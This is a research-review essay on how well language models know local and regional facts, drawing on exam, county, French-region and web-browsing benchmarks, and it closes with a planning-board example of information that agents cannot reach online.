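*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) covers much more than official statistics, with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them by type. Two types concern fixed facts about a region. "Region-anchored" facts, such as major wars and heads of state, appear in widely available reference works, while "region-embedded" facts, such as folk customs and minor historical figures, appear mainly in local sources.

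Every model did worse on the region-embedded facts. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 86.4 per cent of region-anchored and 75.2 per cent of region-embedded questions correctly in the original languages. Random guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so if the model guessed whenever it did not know, it knew about two thirds of the region-embedded answers (50.2/75). That is a high share for facts that are supposed to be scarce outside their region. But exam questions test what a teacher or licensing body has already written down, which excludes most of the knowledge the sceptics have in mind.

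Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models lack altogether. They called a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models taken together did no better than chance on it, both in the original language and in English. Of the questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6 per cent were knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, Ghana had the highest share, at 34.2 per cent, followed by Nigeria, at 30.0 per cent.

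This agrees with the Nigerian statistics test, but a question could count as dark even if every leading model answered it correctly. Most of the 23 models are fairly small. If only the four commercial models and one other answered a question correctly, the score would be 5 out of 23, or 22 per cent, which is below chance.

Requiring failure in both languages doesn't fully remove the language effect either. The Ghanaian questions were originally in languages such as Ga, Ewe and Dagbani, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations. If it mistranslated a question from Ga, the English version would be wrong, and models would fail on both. In Ghana and Nigeria, about half of the dark questions had scores clearly below chance, so models tended to choose the same wrong option. This could be due to a shared misconception, a mistranslation or an error in the answer key.

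The researchers warn against comparing countries or languages on this benchmark, since each has its own exams, subjects and level of difficulty. The benchmark's results by language also differ from those of the Nigerian test. On questions with regional content, all four commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Poor translations could explain this, or models may recall a local fact more easily in the language in which they learned it. Most of the open-weight models did better in English, as the weaker models did in the Nigerian test.

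### When the page is hard to read

The effect of a question's format can also be mistaken for a difference between countries. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on scanned images of over 8,000 civil-service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1 per cent on the Taiwanese questions and 31.3 per cent on the Japanese ones.

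A lack of knowledge about Japan is an unlikely reason, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6 per cent on the Japanese questions. Kim and colleagues blame the pages' mix of vertical text, several scripts and small pronunciation marks, but the older model read the same pages without much trouble. The marking rules may have contributed, since a response counted as wrong unless it ended with the answer in a fixed form and stayed within a length limit. The researchers also acknowledge that the exams differ in difficulty and subject between regions.

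India supplied 30 of the 50 questions that every model got wrong, although it accounts for only about an eighth of the benchmark. Those questions might require knowledge that models lack, or they might combine difficult mathematics with a hard-to-read layout. Giving models the same questions as typed text would help separate these causes. The Nigerian test used typed text, so bad scans of the questions cannot explain its results. Bad scans of source documents could still matter for a browsing agent that finds the right Nigerian report, manages to open it, and then has to read a scanned table.

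## Counties in the United States and regions of France

National comparisons hide differences within countries. A model can do well on questions about the United States but poorly on questions about one rural county, and a good score for France may depend heavily on its answers about Paris. Two recent benchmarks test for these differences, one across American counties and the other across French regions.

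### Questions from the census, Reddit and local newspapers

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The country has just over 3,100 counties, averaging about 100,000 people each.

The questions come from three sources. The census and other official statistics supplied 6,120, covering 34 indicators in each of 180 counties, split equally among urban, suburban and rural. Half of these questions ask for a figure, such as the percentage of workers who commuted by public transport in 2022, and the other half ask how two counties compare.

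OpenAI's o3 model wrote 4,000 questions from posts on local Reddit forums and 4,662 from local news articles. Its instructions for forum posts included a sample question about which fungus linked to bird droppings had raised concern in Honolulu. Its instructions for news articles included one about which consulting firm had been chosen to evaluate zoning in Athens.

The news questions are closer to what the sceptics mean by local knowledge than anything in the benchmarks on countries. But to protect privacy, a filter rejected any question or answer that named an individual, so the benchmark can test whether a model knows which firm advised a county on zoning but not which official chose the firm.

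The researchers tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, two of them both with and without web search. All are now well behind the best models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Web search | Non-numerical questions, % correct | Numerical questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 35.6 | 15.5 |
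| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 43.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | no | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 22.9 | 3.1 |

The best scores were 56.8 per cent on non-numerical questions and 15.5 per cent on numerical ones, both with search. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar split on questions about African countries.

The non-numerical scores may overstate what the models know about the counties. A model with some medical knowledge could narrow the Honolulu fungus down to two candidates without knowing anything about the city. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the comparisons between counties count as non-numerical. If they do, they make up about a quarter of that group, and a model could get many of them right by guessing.

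GPT-4o's scores may understate how well it learned what was in its training text. The forum posts date from January 2024 to March 2025, but the tested version came out in August 2024, so its training text cannot include the later posts.

### What search did to the scores

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on non-numerical questions by 4.3 points, from 52.5 to 56.8 per cent, and left its accuracy on numerical questions unchanged. The paper reports larger gains, of 13.6 points on non-numerical questions and 5.3 on numerical ones, because it compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Flash scored 43.2 per cent on the non-numerical questions.

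The GPT-4.1 figures are for the same model with and without search. With search, its score fell by 11.4 points on non-numerical questions and rose by 9.3 on numerical ones. It also declined to answer 7.1 per cent of the non-numerical questions, having declined none without search, but this doesn't explain all of the loss. If it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored only 42.7 per cent, against 47.0 without search.

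Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 handled the retrieved material badly. The limit of 256 tokens per answer, or roughly 200 words, may have contributed too, because a response that began by summarising web pages might have ended before it reached the answer. Results from two companies' 2025 search tools are also weak evidence of how well search works in general.

### Whether the models' design is to blame

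Gao and colleagues conclude that the low numerical scores reflect "a qualitative limitation in model design" rather than a shortage of training data or parameters. They argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind all these models, are poorly suited to precise facts about places. Their main evidence is that scores were low in models of every size. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy on non-numerical questions was 27.5 per cent at 14 billion parameters and 27.3 per cent at 235 billion.

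The lack of improvement among the larger Qwen3 models is surprising, given how steadily knowledge of obscure facts rose with size in Li's tests. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a transformer, scored nearly twice as high as any of them. The numerical results give even less support to the claim, since the largest Qwen3 model did best of the five. These results may also be based on very few questions, because the published scores and answer rates all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 226, which suggests that the test used a sample of the roughly 3,000 available. If so, the five Qwen3 models answered between 5 and 15 numerical questions correctly, too few to show how accuracy changes with size.

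A simpler explanation is that people rarely write these figures down. Ten of the 34 indicators measure businesses without employees per 1,000 residents in 2018, mostly for single industries such as mining or education. Official tables give the number of businesses, but perhaps nobody had published the rate for a particular county. A model would have to recall the number of businesses and the population, then divide.

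Storage capacity is not the obstacle. The 34 indicators for all 3,142 counties and similar areas come to about 107,000 figures. If an indicator varies by a factor of 1,000 between counties, giving it to within 2 per cent takes about

log₂(ln 1000 / 0.04) ≈ 7.4 bits.

Storing all the figures would take about 800,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter under ideal conditions. At that rate, the figures would fit in 400,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of even the smallest model in the test.

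Transformers can also recall exact figures about counties. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 about every US county. It gave the exact population of many, especially the large ones, but its answers for less common statistics clustered around a few values. This pattern fits a shortage of training text about those statistics much better than a limit in the design of transformers, which should have made the model fail on population too. People state a county's population far more often than its share of overdue mortgages.

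The scoring also made the numerical questions harder, because an answer counted as correct only if it was within 2 per cent of the true value. If 0.5 per cent of a county's workers use public transport, an answer of 0.6 per cent is wrong, although it correctly indicates that very few do. The rule is far too lenient for the year in which the typical homeowner moved in. Two per cent of a year such as 2008 is 40 years, so any plausible answer would be correct. The limit of 256 tokens also left models little room to work out a figure step by step.

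Researchers could easily test these explanations by rescoring the existing answers with a tolerance of 10 or 20 per cent, and by training a small model on the county tables written out as sentences. If that model still failed after training on each figure hundreds of times, the claim about design would be much stronger.

### Thirteen regions of France

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. They cover 12 topics, including history, farming, transport and language. One of the easier questions is which forest in Brittany people associate with the legends of King Arthur. A harder one is which territory, annexed in 1768, kept using Italian in its notarial records until the mid-nineteenth century. A model can answer the harder question using only the date France acquired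 Corsica, without any information about notaries.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest. Each question has four possible answers and an "I don't know" option, which counts as wrong, so a model that guesses among the four would score 25 per cent.

The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Averaging the models' published scores gives this order:

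| Region | Questions | Average correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 141 | 68.0 |
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 63.5 |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2 |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2 |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3 |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3 |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5 |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4 |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3 |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1 |
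| Normandy | 204 | 53.1 |
| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8 |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7 |

The models did best on questions about France as a whole, followed by questions about the capital region, Île-de-France. They scored 12 points lower on neighboring Centre-Val de Loire than on Île-de-France. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute this ranking to how well the training text covers each region.

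Population does not fully explain the ranking, since Corsica has the fewest people of the 13 regions but came second. It has its own language and a distinctive history, so people may write more about it than its size would suggest, and questions about it may be easier to tell apart from questions about its neighbours. Its rank is also uncertain because it is based on only 107 questions.

The mix of topics slightly favours Île-de-France, the Paris region. Models did best on institutions and government, which made up 13 per cent of the questions about Île-de-France and 4 per cent of those about Centre-Val de Loire. They did worse on population statistics, which made up 5 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. The best open-weight model, Luciole-23B, scored 81.2 per cent on Île-de-France and 65.0 per cent on Centre-Val de Loire. Judging by its average score on each topic, the mix of topics accounts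 for only about 3 points of this 16-point gap.

A similar pattern appears across the Spanish-speaking world. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, Kawasaki (2026) asked ten models which words people use in each country, such as *coche* or *carro* for a car. In a multiple-choice test, all ten did worst on Chile and nine did best on Spain, although Mexico has far more Spanish speakers. But the ranking depended partly on the form of the question. Equatorial Guinea came third on average in the multiple-choice test and last when Kawasaki asked about one word at a time.

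### French models and frontier models

Developers in France and elsewhere have trained models mainly on French text, partly to improve their knowledge of France. On *CARTE*, these models' scores ranged from the highest among the 32 open-weight models to no better than chance. The top scorer, Luciole-23B, averaged 75.6 per cent, but it was also one of the two largest models. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.8 per cent, slightly below Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B at 72.8 per cent.

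Claire-7B and CroissantLLM, two older French models, scored about 21 per cent. Without example questions in the prompt, Claire mostly chose option D and CroissantLLM option C, whatever the question. They may have been unable to handle the multiple-choice format, in which case their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge of France.

The benchmark includes 220 questions on regional French, such as local words and expressions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues found that the French models had no consistent advantage on these questions either. They suggest that regional usage is as scarce in French training collections as in multilingual ones.

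Model size affected accuracy more clearly than language did. Average accuracy rose by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, though individual models varied widely. Among three frontier models also tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2 per cent, GLM-5.3-Flash 86.5 and GLM-5.3 85.4.

An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two GLM models, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had no such advantage, so their scores are better evidence of frontier models' knowledge. They answered about 69 per cent of the hardest questions correctly when given no examples, compared with 37 per cent for Luciole-23B. The paper gives regional results only for the 32 open-weight models, so it does not show whether the frontier models are still more accurate on Paris than on the provinces.

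These scores are much higher than those for US counties, but the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. The French benchmark tested newer models, covered larger areas and used multiple-choice questions. Every French question also came from a document that an institution had chosen to publish.

### Estimating a figure without having stored it

A person who has never seen income figures for a Manhattan neighbourhood can still guess that its average income is higher than a remote farming district's. Models can make similar estimates from what they have learned about other places.

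Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLLM*, tested how accurate these estimates could be. They gave the model each location's coordinates, its address, and the names, distances and directions of the ten nearest places on a public map, and asked it to rate a characteristic of the location, such as population density or wealth, from 0.0 to 9.9. They first trained the model on up to 10,000 locations with the correct ratings, then tested it on others.

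The measure of success is r², the square of the correlation between the estimates and the true ratings. The table compares GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, with two simpler methods, each using 1,000 training examples. One simpler method averages the ratings of the five nearest training locations, and the other uses satellite images of lights at night.

| What is estimated | GPT-3.5 | Nearest locations | Night lights |
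|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, worldwide | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth, 48 countries covered by surveys | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Average income, US postal areas | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Home values, US postal areas | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 did better than both methods on all four, so it was using more than the training examples. The place names were essential. With coordinates alone, r² for population density fell from 0.73 to 0.22, while removing the coordinates and keeping the names barely changed it. A model can infer much more about a place's surroundings from a name such as "Theater District" than from a pair of coordinates.

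Errors were slightly larger in sparsely populated and poorer places. After training on 10,000 examples, the average error in population density was 1.09 points on the ten-point scale in the less densely populated half of locations and 0.94 in the denser half. For wealth, it was 0.98 in the poorer half and 0.88 in the richer half. The gap between city and country is much smaller than one would expect from how unevenly people write about them, probably because a model can estimate a village's wealth from the kind of district it is in.

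In a second study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models, without additional training, to rate about 2,000 locations. The ratings still put places in roughly the right order. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.84 for population density and 0.85 for infant mortality.

The models also made systematic errors, such as ranking locations in Africa and India too low for population density. When asked to rate residents' intelligence, morality and attractiveness, for which no true values exist, the models tended to rate people in poorer places lower. The rank correlation between these ratings and infant survival reached 0.70. Estimating from the general character of a place can lead a model to prejudiced ratings of its people in the same way that it leads to useful estimates of its wealth.

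### More information inside than in the answers

Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England showed that a model's internal numbers can yield better estimates than its answers do. They gave Llama 3 unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded both its completions and its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate each figure from the hidden states. They tested the formula on counties in states it had not been fitted on, so it could not succeed just by learning what was typical of each state.

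For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the model's written answers were at least as good as the formula's estimates. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the formula ranked counties much more accurately. A few dozen counties with known values were usually enough to fit it. Reasoning before answering improved a different model's written estimates, but the formula still did better.

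Calderon's team had found that models often store facts they can't recall, but the hidden states here probably contained general information about each county rather than the statistic itself. The formula's estimates followed the true values without matching them exactly. Such estimates would usually fail a test that allows an error of only 2 per cent.

Other studies suggest that estimates get worse at a finer scale and in poorer regions. *Urban-R1* (2025), which trained a model to estimate statistics for urban areas, found that GPT-4o's estimates of house prices had almost no relation to real prices, and sometimes a negative relation. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o relying on broad assumptions from richer regions and overlooking local differences. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested how well models could reconstruct travel routes and found that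 several did far worse in Africa than in North America. The models were not just repeating routes they had seen, since they did about as well on routes from after their training as on earlier ones.

These results weaken step 3 of the sceptical argument, that models have poor knowledge of what people seldom write about, but only for certain kinds of knowledge. Because places of the same kind tend to be alike, a model can estimate that a district is poor, crowded or short of schools even if nobody has written about it. Such estimates might help someone decide where to build support or spend money. But a model can't infer which family owns the quarry, or which of two councillors the mayor listens to, from the kind of place it is, so it would have to find these facts out.

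## How far web search closes the gap

To find out who owns a quarry, a model can search the web for a page that names the owner. The best browsing agents now answer about 90% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of obscure facts known to be on the open web. They do much worse on newer tests in Korean and other languages, though native speakers searching for the same answers also miss at least half of the questions.

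### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a model who founded the brewery in Newport. The model, or software around it, turns the question into a search query. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query. The model reads the top pages and writes an answer.

Web search can fail at every step when the subject is obscure. Suppose the question is about a small brewery in Newport. There are Newports in Wales, Shropshire and Rhode Island, so a query that leaves out the region will mostly return pages about the best-known ones. If nobody has written about the brewery, there is no page to find. If the only source is a paragraph in a parish newsletter, the search engine may rank it below dozens of pages about more famous breweries. The model may also misread the right page, for instance by taking the person who reopened the brewery for its founder. Or it may fall back on what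 it remembers, which is risky for rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on retrieving such facts, points out that models tend to mix them up with popular ones.

A browsing agent repeats these steps many times. It can detect that it has found the wrong Newport and search again, but it has to keep track of what it has already established.

### When a search helps and when it misleads

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of retrieval on rare facts. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, from 16 types of fact in Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

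Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of fact. The exceptions were mostly facts that a model can guess, such as a person's country, which the name often indicates. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 per cent and the best version of GPT-3 scored 19. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models would not learn much of the long tail, but Li's later tests on much larger models showed that this was too pessimistic.

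They then put one Wikipedia paragraph before each question, chosen by either BM25, the keyword method that Kandpal's team also used, or Contriever. Contriever turns the question and each paragraph into lists of numbers and picks the paragraph whose numbers are most similar to the question's, so it can match different wordings of the same idea. Contriever gave better results overall, but BM25 did better on the least popular subjects, probably because exact matching works well for unusual names. With paragraphs chosen by Contriever, a model with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 without any retrieved text.

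GPT-3 gained 7 percentage points from Contriever, but this average hides losses as well as gains:

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions, % | Paragraph contained the answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24 | 83 |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17 | 88 |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong both times | 49 | 11 |

The table also shows which step failed. Given a paragraph to read, GPT-3 got 59 per cent of the questions wrong. This comprises 52 per cent of all questions where the paragraph did not contain the answer and 7 per cent where it did. Nearly nine in ten errors therefore came from failing to find a suitable paragraph.

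Retrieved paragraphs that lacked the answer also made GPT-3 less accurate. On those questions, it was right about 22 per cent of the time from memory and about 10 per cent with the paragraph. This is why retrieval can lower accuracy on popular subjects. A model can often answer those questions from memory, so even a good paragraph helps little, and a bad one can still lead to a wrong answer.

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. For each type of fact, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. The best system using this rule scored 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. The rule also roughly halved the cost of running GPT-3.

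*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa et al., 2024) refined the rule by considering how often the subject and the type of fact appear together. Large models often recall common kinds of facts even about less common subjects. For example, a model might correctly name the country a small town is in but still need to look up its mayor.

Newer models are less easily misled by wrong documents, but the search step still matters most. *IRB* (2026), which presents a method for automatically generating factual tests, found that frontier models differed in accuracy without retrieved documents but reached similar accuracy with them. Reasoning models coped better when the documents were wrong. The paper concludes that improving search now raises accuracy more, and more cheaply, than improving the model.

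### Subjects that share a name

Some of the failures on PopQA were due to ambiguous questions. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8 to 30 per cent of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar tests were about something whose name was not unique. A question asking for John Murray's occupation has many correct answers, but the answer key accepts only those for one John Murray.

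The team used links between Wikipedia entries to clarify which subject each question was about. This raised accuracy by up to 24.7 per cent, and models with retrieval gained much more than models working from memory. The likely reason is that an added detail, such as a birthplace, helps a search engine find the right page but doesn't help a model that has never learned about the John Murray in question.

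Earlier tests therefore understated what models could do with rare subjects, especially with search. But people who need local information may not know the details needed to clarify their questions. Someone who knows a surname from a land dispute may not know which of several people in the district it refers to. An agent would have to find the candidates and tell them apart, which a test with clarified questions doesn't measure.

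Xion and colleagues also found that fetching more documents did not by itself improve accuracy, but accuracy was high when they gave the models exactly the right information. Extra pages help only if the system can discard those about the wrong person.

### BrowseComp and the English web

PopQA asks for one fact about a named subject, which a single search can often find. OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test longer searches. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's makers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve them.

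About a year and a half later, the leading models solved roughly nine in ten of them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 for Claude Fable 5. In a separate test in August 2026 by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 86.2 to 91.3) with up to 25 rounds of search.

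Some of these answers may come from memory instead of search. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer benchmark, points out that models can answer more of BrowseComp's trivia-like questions unaided as they learn more facts. When the team gave 500 of its own very difficult questions to seven models without internet access, at least one model answered 121 of them correctly. Some were lucky guesses, but the team removed 77 questions as too easy to answer without searching.

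### Searching the Korean web

Success on BrowseComp does not fully carry over to other languages. For *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had Korean speakers write 300 questions on subjects such as Korean media, places, schools and sport. Every answer had to be available in public web text, and every question required at least four steps or conditions. To answer one of them, a model must find the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection of a poet who is identified only through question 29 of a 2018 practice exam.

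GPT-5.5 answered 45.7 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with a reported 84.4 per cent on BrowseComp. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30.0 per cent, compared with 83.4 per cent on BrowseComp. Models developed in Korea scored no higher than 10.3 per cent, so training aimed at Korean users gave them no visible advantage.

Lee and colleagues allowed only ten searches per question, so the drop is not all due to language. GPT-5.5 used an average of 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, so it must often have run out. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 for two weaker models on 100 questions, one model's accuracy fell from 29 to 28 per cent and the other's rose from 12 to 16. They did not test a stronger model, which might make better use of the extra searches.

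The researchers found in the agents' logs that many errors came after an agent had found relevant evidence. One question asked for a K-pop group that met conditions on a competition before its debut, a member's nationality and its album releases. The correct answer was Ladies' Code, but the agent searched for each condition separately, never checked them all against the same list of groups, and answered with Winner, which did not meet the album condition. In another case, an agent settled on a television drama too early and then searched only among that drama's songs.

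GPT-3's failures in 2022 came mostly from not finding the right paragraph, while the Korean failures often came from losing track between pages, which matters less for simple questions. If each question took four independent steps, all equally likely to succeed, GPT-5.5's score of 45.7 per cent would imply a success rate of about 82 per cent per step (the fourth root of 0.457). This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and their errors are not independent, but an agent that fails on half of these questions may still find most facts that take one or two searches.

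### Thirteen languages, videos and scanned pages

The benchmark Aji's team published in October 2026 is even harder. It has 423 questions in 13 languages, written by native or highly fluent speakers, and about 64 per cent need something other than text. Videos are relevant to 39 per cent of the questions, and PDFs, books or scanned documents to 30 per cent.

A German question begins with a video of a truck-driving game in which the player comments on a speed-limit sign. The agent has to find the video, identify the real street, use a map to find a bank near the sign, and look up which division had the second-highest operating profit in the bank's pay report for 2010. The question is contrived, but someone investigating an unfamiliar place might well need to match a video to a street or find a figure in an old report.

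Aji and colleagues tested five models with their developers' own search tools, and three of them also with a separate search service called Exa:

| Model | Correct with developer's search, % | Correct with Exa, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.6 | – |

With their developers' search tools, all five models scored below 58 per cent. Switching search tools changed the scores by 7 to 10 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gemini models. Aji and colleagues suggest that Gemini is closely adapted to Google's services, including YouTube. Access to the right search index can therefore matter as much as the choice between leading models.

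GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4 per cent on BrowseComp and at most 26.7 per cent on this benchmark. This gap does not measure the effect of language, because most of the questions also involve images, sound or scanned pages, and the question writers made them harder as they discovered what models did badly. The team did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the best current score may be higher.

### How well people do with the same questions

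A low score could mean that agents search badly or that the answers are hard for anyone to find. Lee and colleagues gave 60 Korean questions to native speakers, who had 30 minutes for each and could use search engines but not language models. Half of the questions came from the human-written set and half from an extra set that an AI agent wrote to exploit the models' weaknesses. The native speakers solved 9 of the 60 questions, and GPT-5.5 solved 26. On the human-written half, the native speakers solved 1 and GPT-5.5 solved 15.

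Aji and colleagues allowed more time. Native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese answered 15 of 30 questions correctly, averaging about 90 minutes per question, while Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13. In Indonesian, people got 6 of 10 right and the model got 3, but in Vietnamese the model led 7 to 6. People and the model both answered 8 of the questions correctly, and between them they answered 20 of the 30. On the full benchmark, Gemini took about 18 minutes per question.

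These samples are small and the Korean time limit was strict, but they give no sign that native speakers have a large advantage over agents when both have to search. None of these people was chosen for already knowing the answer, so a sceptic about AI power could reply that agents should be compared with the official or shopkeeper who has known the fact for years.

When people failed on a Korean question, they usually left it unanswered, whereas GPT-5.5 usually gave a wrong answer. People left 44 of their 51 unsolved questions unanswered, while GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 24 of the 34 it failed. On the full human-written set, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average.

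### Facts on the web and facts in general

The writers of all these browsing tests checked that each answer was on the open web. The scores therefore measure how often an agent finds a fact that is there to be found. If w is the share of the facts someone wants that are on the open web, and s is the agent's success rate on those, the agent will find

w × s

of the total. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will find only 45 per cent of the facts if half of them are online. The browsing tests estimate s and reveal nothing about w, which depends on what people have published and who can read it.

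They probably also underestimate s for ordinary questions, because their makers throw out the easy ones. To create the extra Korean set, Lee and colleagues had an AI agent write difficult questions based on Korean web pages. They rejected 168 of its 268 questions, most of them because the answer appeared directly in search results. Someone asking who chairs a town's planning committee usually knows the town's name and does not have to work it out from a chain of clues.

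None of the browsing benchmarks compares famous and obscure subjects using otherwise equally difficult questions, so they cannot show exactly how much of the closed-book gap remains after a long search. In older tests, search nearly removed the difference between rich and poor countries for one model from 2023, but gave uneven results on US counties. A capable agent that can run many searches probably has little difficulty finding a fact that appears in ordinary English text under a distinctive name. The remaining failures occur mostly when the answer is in a video or a scan, several subjects share a name, or the agent has to combine many clues.

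Step 4 of the sceptical argument, that models cannot easily make up for what they lack, is therefore mostly wrong about published text. It has more support for published material in other forms, but agents' rapid improvement on BrowseComp is a reason to expect that support to weaken. The sceptics have a stronger case about w, the share of local knowledge that anyone has put on the open web.

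## Local information that search and browsing agents cannot reach

Nobody has measured what share of local knowledge is on the open web, though researchers have measured related things, such as how many towns post their planning documents and how many old web pages have disappeared. Suppose a developer wants to build twelve flats on the site of a closed garage in a New York town of 7,000 people. The developer asks an agent how the town's planning board is likely to decide and whose opinion counts there.

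### How the board will vote, and who sways it

The agent can easily find the rules. According to the New York Department of State's *Record Keeping*, a training course for local boards, a site plan needs votes from a majority of the full board, so an absent member has the same effect as a vote against. If the county's planning agency has recommended rejection, approval needs one vote more than a majority. A board of seven would then need five votes, and if two members were away, a single vote against would block the flats.

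The minutes must record every motion and how each member voted. An agent could use ten years of minutes to work out how often the board approves small blocks of flats. If the board approves nine in ten, a prediction of approval will usually be right, even if the agent finds out nothing else.

Minutes contain much less information about influence. If the board votes unanimously on 95 of 100 applications, members disagree on only five, and those votes don't record who persuaded whom. According to the course, word-for-word minutes are usually impractical, and secretaries should leave out their impressions of a speaker's mood or tone.

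The board's written reasons can be misleading too. They have to survive a challenge in court, and according to the course, general community opposition is not a valid ground for refusal. A board that disliked the flats because the neighbours were angry would have to find another reason, such as traffic or drainage, and support it with facts. An agent that believed those reasons might advise the next developer to improve the drainage, when the board's actual concern was the neighbours' opposition.

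A recording of the hearing would reveal more, such as which speakers the members listened to and who changed their minds. But recording is optional according to the course, and towns need to keep a voice recording for only four months after they approve the minutes. Boards can also meet in private for a few listed reasons, such as a lawsuit. The New York Department of State's *Public meetings and hearings* instructs boards to file minutes of the actions they take in these sessions, but the minutes need not include the discussion.

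Other relevant conversations happen outside the meeting. Neighbours may be organising against the flats in a private Facebook group, and the developer may have telephoned a board member. The course says members should not conceal such calls, and it counts their personal knowledge of a site as part of the evidence, so some of what they know should reach the record. No rule requires anyone to record that three members usually follow the advice of a retired engineer who sits in the front row. People who attend regularly would know this, and it may be the most useful answer to the developer's second question.

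### Seven barriers

The missing information in this example falls into seven groups, according to what keeps it from the agent.

| Barrier | Planning-board example | What would make the information available |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Three members follow the retired engineer | Someone who knows has to say so |
| On paper only | The application file in the clerk's office | A records request, or a decision to scan the file |
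| Scanned or in tables | Traffic counts attached to the application | Software that reads page images reliably |
| Spoken in audio or video | The public hearing | Transcription, if a recording exists |
| Behind a login or in a messaging group | The neighbours' Facebook group | Permission from the people in it |
| Behind a paywall or a block on AI crawlers | The county newspaper's reports | A subscription or a licence |
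| Deleted | Minutes from before the town changed its website | A surviving copy |

Several barriers can block access to the same fact. If a town discarded its tape of a hearing and the only reporter at the hearing worked for a newspaper that has since taken down its website, an agent would need a copy of the tape or of the newspaper's report.

### What towns post

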